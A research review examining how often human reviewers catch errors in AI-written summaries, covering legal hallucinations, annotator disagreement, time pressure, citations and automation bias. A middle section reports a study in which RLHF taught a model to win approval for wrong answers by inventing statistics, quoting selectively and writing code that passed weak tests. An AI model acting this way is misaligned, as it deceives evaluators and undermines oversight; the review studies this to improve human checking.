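### No catch rate for practising lawyers

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in AI summaries and counted how many of them practising lawyers caught. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, describes studies of hallucinations in general-purpose models, errors in commercial research tools, law professors' preferences between AI and human answers, and the automatic checking of citations. None of these studies measures how often a lawyer notices that an AI text is wrong.

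Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, put errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI models, but not lawyers, could find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Lawyers could take the same test, and their results would provide a baseline for judging GPT-5's.

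A test on summaries would also be easy to set up. Midwest Frontier AI describes a later trial at the University of Minnesota in which participants had to summarise a legal rule using only five supplied sources. Researchers could change one element of the rule in a finished summary, give it to lawyers with the five sources, and count how many noticed the error.

Court cases can't show how often lawyers catch fabrications. By 9 June 2026, a database kept by the data scientist Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations, 1,115 of them in the United States, according to the Law Gazette (2026). Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number rises each year. These totals show that lawyers and people representing themselves do miss fabrications, but nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers removed before filing or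 how many remain unnoticed in filings. The annual rise could mean that people check less, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have learned to look for fabrications.

The cases also mostly involve citations to authorities that don't exist, which are among the easiest fabrications to confirm because anyone with a legal database can look up a case name. A real case that doesn't support the point takes much longer to check because someone has to read it, and *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes such misrepresentations as much harder to detect. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said much the same about misleading summaries. One had asked commercial legal research tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable and cited real cases, but often misstated what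 the cases said.

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, found errors of this kind in his students' work, though he missed several at first. In LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, he describes studying the assignments of 28 students he had encouraged to use AI and trained to verify its output. Invented sources were rare. More often, a student cited a real source for something it didn't say. One wrote that Caterpillar's self-driving trucks had moved more than 5 billion tons of material in the 2021–22 calendar year. The source gave the 5 billion tons but not the period.

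The added dates are the same kind of fabrication as "armed" in the surveillance summary. Alimardani found such errors only after spending several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source, and he doubts he would have found many of them in ordinary marking. He doesn't report how many errors he missed the first time, so his account gives no detection rate. But he is a specialist who had access to the sources, knew the students had used AI and was responsible for judging the work.

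### When readers disagree about the errors

Unless researchers planted the errors, someone has to list them before anyone can calculate a catch rate. The clinical audits showed how often experts disagree about what belongs on that list, and other readers disagree about it too.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short AI-written hotel descriptions, each based on a longer text. They paid 124 online workers to mark every passage that was incorrect, misleading or impossible to confirm from the source, and two workers marked each of the 496 descriptions. Between 28% and 38% of one set of marks overlapped with the other, depending on how the researchers grouped and compared them. When a match also required the same error type, the overlap fell to between 10% and 22%.

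Many of these workers were careless, so the figures don't show how much two careful readers would agree. The researchers had included two obvious errors as attention checks, one of which was a claim that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed, despite a bonus for doing so. Many also marked text that was correct. Experts at the hotel search company trivago reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them.

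The false alarms were more common when the source was long. The researchers suspect that workers marked statements as unsupported when they couldn't find them quickly, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. An impatient reader can therefore mistake a true statement for a fabrication, as well as assume that a fabricated statement must be in the source somewhere.

An overlap of about a third can't be converted directly into a catch rate, because the rate depends partly on how many of the marked passages were real errors. Suppose the workers found errors independently. If every marked passage was a real error, each worker caught about a third of the errors. If only half were real errors, as the expert check suggests, and the two workers never made the same false alarm, then all of the overlap falls on real errors and each worker caught about two thirds of them.

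A faulty answer key distorts reviewers' scores. If half of the key's entries are not errors, a perfect reviewer will ignore them and score 50%. If the key leaves out real errors, a reviewer who finds them will appear to raise false alarms.

Lawyers also differ in their judgements of the same summary. The company that supplied the summaries for Nielsen and colleagues had two attorneys rate 100 of them independently. Both attorneys considered 58 ready to publish, both objected to 9, and they disagreed about the other 33. They therefore agreed on 67, compared with about 57 to 62 if they had approved summaries at the same rates but at random. Some of their objections must have concerned style, since they were judging quality in general. OpenAI's hired readers also agreed only about 75% of the time when they compared two summaries or two criticisms, where guessing would give about 50%.

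A catch rate based on such a key means little without the rate at which the people who wrote the key agree with each other. If one attorney's objections were the answer key for those 100 summaries, the other attorney would have caught between 21% and 100% of the "errors", depending on which attorney raised the objection in each of the 33 disagreements. If each raised about half of them, the figure would be about 35%. A reviewer who scored 35% against that key would have done as well as the second attorney, so the other 65% could not be assumed to be all real errors that the reviewer missed.

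## Does fluent, persuasive writing make errors harder to catch?

OpenAI's hired readers missed flaws that other people had hidden on purpose, but a language model can also learn to write misleading text without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model (the *reward model*) to imitate those judgements, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well. An answer can score well because it is right, or because it looks right to people like those who gave the judgements.

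Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people catch fewer wrong answers after this training.

### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small model, to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose between two answers and wrote a short argument for its choice. They first trained it to imitate examples, then trained it further in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. They based one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

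Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through a freelancing site. Each evaluator saw the question, the passage, and the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to say how likely the answer was to be right. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers counted any confidence above 50% as approval.

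| Reward model imitated | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Evaluators' judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |

The share of wrong answers that reviewers caught fell from 59% to 35% in one run and from 53% to 30% in the other, while the model's accuracy barely improved.

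The approval rates for wrong answers come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the fall. Evaluators didn't know which version had written an answer, and none saw the same question twice. They used the full three minutes for both versions, so they were not trying less hard. The problem was not limited to a few gullible people, since 71% of evaluators made more mistakes after the first training run and 76% after the second. The researchers had already dropped ten recruits for poor accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model.

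The evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to approve answers. Their overall error rate in the first run rose to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing at random. If half the answers were right and the evaluators' sensitivity, *d'*, had stayed the same, they would also have approved more right answers, and by a rough calculation their error rate would have stayed near 44%.

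In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer. The model became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of its wrong answers rose much less than when it was rewarded for approval. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that the reward for approval, rather than extra training alone, made the wrong answers persuasive.

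### What made the wrong answers convincing

The model invented evidence before and after training, but its earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. When asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read, the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. Before training it argued for this in general terms, but afterwards it produced quotations that named researchers and put the benefit to the British economy at $1.7 billion a year. One evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct, although they concerned national economies, not publishers' income.

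The trained model also quoted selectively. In a science fiction story whose rulers are robots, it quoted lines to argue that they were aliens, and an evaluator accepted these as the evidence needed. Looking up the quotations doesn't expose this kind of error because they are in the source, so the reviewer has to read what the model left out.

The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes drifted from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. These changes happened together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

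### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue that flaws in the training caused much of the effect. The code cut each story to about its first 482 tokens, which left too little information to answer roughly 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the story, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right.

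The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena run with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts, and gave both the model and the reward model the full text of each story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, Llama 3.1 learned little, but it did not become less accurate as its reward rose.

Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many developers have to cut long texts. They say they left the story out of the reward model's input because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long source either.

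The critics have a strong case that the experiment exaggerates how often ordinary training produces misleading models. The result for reviewers is less affected because, regardless of how the model had learned to write more persuasive arguments, evaluators approved more wrong answers when they read them, even with the story in front of them.

The critics did not repeat the test on people, and nobody seems to have run the same before-and-after comparison with a current model. The Llama 3.1 result suggests that a stronger, properly trained model would give fewer wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether people would catch the ones that remain.

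### Smooth prose

"Fluency" can mean smooth prose, a confident tone or plausible detail. The surveillance summary's "two armed men" is smooth. "Two men, clearly armed" is also confident, and "two men armed with rifles (log, 06:40)" adds detail. Researchers can vary these features separately. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a study of AI fact-checking, used six answers to each claim, combining two levels of detail with three of confidence.

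No experiment seems to have compared how often reviewers catch the same fabrication in a clumsy summary and in a polished one. The closest evidence comes from a study of news texts, *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), in which 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of texts written by people or by one of six language models. They could not tell human from machine writing, and they rated text from models as small as Llama-2-7B no differently from text by GPT-4o, a much larger model. This evidence is indirect because the participants were not looking for errors. But if small models already write so smoothly that readers would not notice an improvement, further polish is unlikely to make errors much harder to catch.

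Clear writing can even help reviewers catch errors. Wen and colleagues also trained a model to write computer programs, rewarding it when a program passed two simple tests. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterward, which were harder to read. The earlier programs were often divided into clear parts, so students could find the faulty part by reading. With the later programs, they relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

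The training had rewarded passing simple tests, so poor readability was not the only cause. Chandna and his co-authors also point out that the model's tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. Still, the example is evidence against the idea that errors are hardest to catch in polished writing.

### Confident wording

If a model writes confidently when it is right and hesitantly when it is wrong, its tone helps readers judge its accuracy. Researchers therefore have to separate tone from accuracy to measure the effect of confident wording by itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did this by randomly assigning a tone to each piece of AI reasoning, some of which were faulty. It changed only the wording, adding "may" or "perhaps" to some pieces and "definitely" or "obvious" to others. The paper cites earlier research in which confident wording raised trust even in wrong answers and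 hedging lowered trust.

Hedges help most when they appear on the errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner that was sometimes wrong. When the researchers added hedges to only the partner's incorrect turns, people caught 66% of those turns, compared with 41% without hedges. They accepted 74% of the correct turns, compared with 79% without hedges, a difference that could be due to chance.

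The researchers could do this because they knew which turns were wrong. When the hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 fell on correct turns. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of correct turns also fell, by about 18 points. Neither change was statistically significant, and with so few turns the experiment could have missed a real effect. The pattern is consistent with poorly placed hedges making people more suspicious of everything.

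Some systems mark uncertain text instead of hedging it. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking the relationships between facts didn't change agreement, but people opened fewer links and ran fewer web searches. The researchers suspect people relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves.

Lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI search to 4,927 American adults. For one group, they highlighted statements in green if web sources supported them and in orange if sources conflicted. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, but people spent about five seconds less on each page. They may have discounted the answer and moved on. An approver who did the same with a target package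 would be more sceptical of it but wouldn't have caught any errors.

### Explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of supporting detail on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The AI gave a bare answer, an answer with a paragraph of explanation written by GPT-4o, an answer with three links, or an answer with both. The links led to real, relevant web pages that were generally accurate.

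| Theta's answer came with | People gave the same answer when it was right | People gave the same answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Participants also saw Theta's answer before giving their own, which may have encouraged agreement. The comparisons within each column matter more.

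Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. People could not tell good explanations from bad ones. They rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With an explanation, they were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so explaining a wrong answer seems to satisfy the curiosity that might otherwise have led them to the error.

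Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. This supports Wen and colleagues' observation that consistency makes errors harder to catch, although the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. It also shows how little some readers check, since the Brazil explanation itself contained the figures needed to see that the country has only about half of the continent's population.

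### Citations that nobody opens

Links, unlike explanations, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, even though the linked sources were generally accurate. The rate was 24% for people who had links but opened none and 19.5% for people who had no links. People who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the links may have helped less than these figures suggest.

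Citations can also increase trust among readers who never look at them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the reader held the mouse over it. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, and the address alone could not show whether the page supported the answer.

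Ding and colleagues showed some participants answers with random citations taken from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in these answers about 0.27 points lower than in answers with valid citations, which the researchers take as a sign that citation quality matters. That is hard to believe, because the two kinds of citation looked identical until someone held the mouse over them. If people checked only a tenth of the answers, trust in those would have had to drop by nearly three points to produce the gap. But when people did check random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, only about half a point below cited answers in general. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, so the gap may be due to chance.

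Li and Aral found that references raised trust in an answer by 0.09 points out of 7, and that replacing one of them with a broken or irrelevant link made no detectable difference. According to the abstract, even hallucinated references increase trust, but the effect is small and the other references usually remained valid. Both experiments measured trust in an answer, not whether people accepted a false statement, so they show that readers give credit for citations they haven't checked, but not how many errors they miss as a result.

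### Style or ease of checking?

These results are easier to explain by what a reviewer can check than by how well the text reads. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly summarises research on citations as showing that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. A link gives the reader a reason to trust the answer and a way to test it, while an explanation gives them more to believe and nothing independent to compare it with.

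In the surveillance summary, too, adding "(log, 06:40)" after "armed" would probably make the word more believable to readers who don't open the log, but those who do could check one entry instead of searching forty pages.

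## How much does time pressure reduce checking?

Checking every statement in an AI-written summary takes far longer than reading it. Clinical Trials Arena reports that a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one summary for hallucinations. The figure comes from *Faithfulness Hallucination Detection in Healthcare AI*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the medical software company Mendel.

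### What a full check costs

The researchers had GPT-4o and Llama-3 each summarise 50 detailed medical notes in about 500 words. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) lists the labels used, which covered five kinds of medical event, from patient history to follow-up, as well as events in the wrong order and faulty reasoning from correct facts. Labellers had to find each error and decide what kind it was. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes at 240 words a minute, and labelling took roughly 44 times as long.

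Ordinary reviewers don't have to classify errors, so 92 minutes is probably too high for everyday review. Mendel also has an interest in making manual checking look expensive, since it promoted its own error-detection software when it announced the paper (Mendel, 2024).

Experts in other projects worked faster. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts each labelled 100 doctor-written summaries in 30 hours and 100 AI-generated ones in 20 hours, or about 18 and 12 minutes per summary. The AI summaries covered only 20 patients, so the experts could reuse what they had learned about each one. Annotators for *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3* (2023) spent 15 to 20 minutes on each single-document sample.

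Physicians may underestimate how long they spend checking. In the Stanford trial of overnight hospital summaries, they thought the tool saved them more than 10 minutes per discharge summary, but time logs showed a saving of at most three minutes (Stanford University, 2026). The researchers suggest that checking and revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. A hospital that planned its staffing around the physicians' impressions would leave too little time for review.

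### What a reviewer can check in three minutes

Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators 5,000-token passages, which are about 3,750 words long and would take 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In the three minutes allowed, evaluators could read only 720 words at that speed, or 19% of the passage, so they had to sample it. They also had to read the question and the model's argument, which left less time for the passage.

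Suppose a summary makes *n* claims, one of them fabricated, and the reviewer has time to verify *k* of them, chosen at random. If *r* is the chance that the reviewer recognises the error when checking the fabricated claim, then

catch rate = (k / n) × r

The table applies this to a summary with 20 claims that each take 90 seconds to verify, assuming *r* is 80%. The last column is for a reviewer who starts with the five claims that matter most to the decision, and includes only fabrications among those five.

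| Time available | Claims verified | Catch rate, claims chosen at random | Catch rate for errors in the five key claims, if checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2 | 8% | 32% |
| 7.5 minutes | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 80% | 80% |

If the fabrication is equally likely to be in any of the 20 claims, starting with the key claims doesn't raise the overall catch rate, and a reviewer with three minutes still catches it only 8% of the time. But the errors they catch are ones that could change the decision. For example, whether the two men in the surveillance summary were armed matters more to an approver than the colour of their pickup.

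The reviewer could catch more fabrications overall only by picking the claims most likely to be false. Those are hard to identify when fabrications read as true, and a reviewer who spends three minutes on the oddest-looking claims could do worse than one who picks at random.

The calculation also assumes that every claim takes equally long to check. This favours the reviewer, because checking a fabricated detail like "armed" means searching the whole source. At 300 words a page, a forty-page log takes 50 minutes to read. Searching it for words such as "rifle" and "weapon" is quicker, but could miss an entry that uses a different word. A reviewer who runs out of time halfway through has not settled the claim, and may well let it stand. Time pressure can therefore lower *r* as well as *k*.

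### Wrong advice under a time limit

No published experiment appears to have varied how long people had to review AI summaries with planted errors. The closest experiments varied how long people had to do a short task with AI advice.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants could check the AI's recommendation by working through the rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

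In the main test, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with no timer and others with a clock that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The clock turned red when it ran out, but nothing else happened. People who saw the AI's recommendation along with the question accepted 41% of the wrong or second-best recommendations without a timer and 59% with one. The average time per alien fell from 76 seconds to 41, which suggests that people with a timer worked through fewer of the rules.

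Under time pressure, the accuracy of people with AI help fell only from 77% to 74%, because the AI was usually right. The accuracy of people without AI help fell from 66% to 51%. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would not see that its staff were accepting more of the AI's mistakes, and would conclude that the AI had protected them from time pressure.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes an experiment in which 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. They had practised on 15 cases and believed the AI advising them was 85% accurate. The researchers reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% when they had 25. The sample was small, and the true gain from the extra time could be between about 2 and 27 percentage points.

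On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, regardless of how much time they had. The extra seconds therefore seem to have raised their sensitivity, *d'*, rather than just making them more willing to object.

### Experiments that found no clear effect

Swaroop and colleagues had first run a version in which the same 159 people worked both with and without a timer, in alternating five-minute blocks. Participants accepted wrong or second-best advice 56% of the time with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. After working with the timer, they kept up the faster pace without it, which made the two conditions more alike. Practice may account for some of that speed.

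In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. For half of the images, participants had a 10-second countdown. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each time. The 280 estimates include many for which the advice was right, so 7% is not the rate at which participants missed the AI's errors. With so few cases, the experiment could also have missed a rise to about 11%.

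The countdown did make the experts rely more on the AI. The average weight they gave its estimate rose from 0.49 to 0.55, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. When experts followed wrong advice, their final estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group, that gap could be due to chance. In the same data, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, 2024) found that experts tended to give the AI more weight when it agreed with their own earlier mistake, but this tendency seemed weaker under time pressure.

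In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* by Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), 129 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw the faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, answered, saw a facial recognition system's decision, and could then change their answer. They changed 17.7% of their answers after 2 seconds and 14.8% after 10 seconds, partly because their first answers were less accurate after 2 seconds and so differed from the system's more often.

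When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level in the 2-second condition and by 31% in the 10-second condition. This difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the test was weak. The faces had also disappeared before the advice arrived, so participants had to rely on memory, whereas a reviewer can usually reopen the source.

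Time pressure can make people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and cutting the time for revising it usually reduced reliance. One explanation for these mixed results is that hurried people keep whichever answer they already have. People who answer first would then keep their own answer, but a reviewer who starts with an AI summary would keep the AI's.

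People also differ a lot in how often they accept bad advice. In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, those who accepted the most in the first half tended to do so again in the second. Confidence may be one reason. When the system in the face-matching experiment was wrong, participants switched to its answer on 33% of the trials where they had called their first answer a guess, but on only 7% of those where they had been definite.

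### Less use of the source

The evidence that hurried people search less thoroughly is more consistent. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people examining medical X-rays with an automated aid searched the images less when time was short. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure, averaged over bags screened with and without an automated aid. Misses rose by about 9 percentage points and false alarms by 4. Because both rose, the screeners had become worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, not just more inclined to judge bags safe.

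In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues gave 109 medical students and clinicians 16 clinical questions to answer from memory, then let them search the medical literature for 3, 6 or 9 minutes per question. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65% when participants felt they had plenty of time, but only from 31% to 41% when they felt rushed. Rushed participants were also more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Because the researchers grouped the answers by how rushed people felt rather than by the actual time limit, harder questions may explain part of the gap. The experiment shows how time pressure weakens checking even when people have no AI answer to rely on.

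All of these experiments used artificial deadlines. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' real time pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A queue might have a weaker effect than a countdown because the reviewer can spend longer on a difficult case, or a stronger one because the pressure lasts all day.

### Why extra time may not be enough

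OpenAI's hired readers missed most of the hidden flaws even without a time limit. More time increases *k* in the formula only if the reviewer uses it to verify more claims, and a reviewer who thinks the summary is fine has little reason to do that.

Starting with an AI's account may also reduce what people gain from extra time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city council members and decide whether to accept a company's offer over polluted water. They had seven documents to read and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all.

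People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when given 10 minutes, but those who began without it tended to do better when given 30. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began without the chatbot, but only modestly improved those of people who started with it. Given 30 minutes, people who started with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. The experiment doesn't measure how often people catch errors, because the researchers found no misrepresentations in the chatbot's answers when they tested it. But someone who hasn't absorbed the source is less likely to notice when a summary departs from it.

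Time spent on a document is weak evidence that someone checked it. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described staying active through long interactions without thinking about the content. They also said that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. They said they checked less when the stakes seemed low, so a reviewer with an important file might use extra time better than a hired reader would. These findings rest on participants' own accounts.

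Slow checking seems to find more errors, but not all of them. The two experts who spent about 12 minutes on each AI-written patient summary listed 114 hallucinations in 100 summaries and agreed on about 59% of them. If every error on the final list was marked by at least one expert, each expert found about 79% of them on average. The true figure would be lower if both experts missed some of the same errors, so even the 80% chance of recognition assumed in the table may be optimistic.

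## Do reviewers miss more when the system has usually been right?

A reviewer with plenty of time may still not check the source if the system has rarely been wrong. Most of the AI drafts in the message experiment were sound, and the researchers suspected that this made the physicians less attentive to the faulty ones.

Two effects could make reviewers miss more when the system has usually been right. People who have come to trust a machine may check it less. People also tend to miss things that are rare, even when they keep looking and have no machine to trust. A more accurate model might make both problems worse, because reviewers would trust it more and have fewer errors to find.

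### Trust in a system with a steady record

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that people watch a machine less closely once they have grown used to it. In two experiments, 40 people ran a flight simulation, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges for faults. The routine missed some faults, which the person then had to notice and correct.

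*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first of these experiments in more detail. Each of 24 adults had four gauges on screen, with pointers that wandered around the centre of the scale. A pointer drifted away from the centre sixteen times every ten minutes. Usually a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to press the right key.

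For some participants, the automation caught the same share of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between those two levels. The researchers told everyone that it was not completely reliable. In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the faults missed by the automation they caught. After 40 minutes, people whose automation varied were catching more than 80% of those faults, while people whose automation was consistent were still catching few. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the consistent group caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

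Participants did about equally badly with automation that caught 14 of 16 faults and with automation that caught 9 of 16, as long as the rate stayed constant, so the experiment doesn't quite show that people check a more accurate system less. If the groups were equal in size, only six people worked at each level, so it could have missed a moderate difference. But the researchers had expected constancy to matter, because they reasoned that people form a view of a machine early and stop revising it if nothing changes.

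If the same is true of text, a reviewer could become complacent about a mediocre model, provided that it was steadily mediocre.

A later review, quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military cadets, found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison can't establish that, because the constantly accurate systems were also more predictable. When Parasuraman and his co-workers separated accuracy from predictability, only predictability made a clear difference.

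The 1993 paper reports that people who only had to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, however the automation's reliability varied. An officer who reads one summary at a time may still be at risk, because the review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in single tasks too. It typically occurred when people were diagnosing something rather than monitoring it and when checking the machine was complicated. Reviewing summaries looks more like these diagnostic tasks, because checking the word "armed" in the surveillance summary means searching a forty-page log, whereas anyone can check a gauge at a glance. The evidence is patchy, though, since Lyell and Coiera note that few studies tested whether automation bias was significantly greater than in a control condition.

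The automation in the gauge experiments also failed by staying silent. The closest parallel in a summary is an omission, such as the ninety minutes of cloud that the surveillance summary leaves out, whereas a fabrication puts something false in front of the reader. The mammography study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes did use wrong suggestions, but it began with ten correct ones to build the system's credibility. Every radiologist saw those ten, so the study can't show how much they contributed to the later misses.

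### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how often people miss a target in images when it is seldom there. People missed the target 7% of the time when half of the images contained it and 30% of the time when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*. It occurs even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

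Wolfe and a colleague later proposed that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they say a target is there. In signal detection theory, the second change is a higher threshold for objecting.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where about half the displays contained a target with one where fewer did, usually 2% to 5%. People were far less willing to report a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, *d'*, did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts, possibly because journals are less likely to publish small studies that find nothing, so the true average may be lower.

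Raising the threshold for querying a statement is often sensible when fabrications are rare. Suppose a reader has a *d'* of 1.53 and a missed fabrication is 20 times as bad as a needless query. If 5% of statements are fabricated, the reader does the least total harm by catching 79% of the fabrications and querying 23% of the correct statements. If 1% are fabricated, the best policy is to catch only 39% and query 3.5%. A reader can therefore miss a much larger share of the fabrications without being careless, because most of the extra queries needed to catch them would be wasted. This becomes a problem when an organisation considers a missed error far worse than the reader does.

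People can lower the threshold again if given a reason. Kunar and her colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to search 500 mammograms, of which 4% contained an obvious cancer. The researchers falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. Those participants missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their *d'* did not change significantly.

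### Specialists at work

Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. The researchers added them slowly over nine months, so only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read showed a cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

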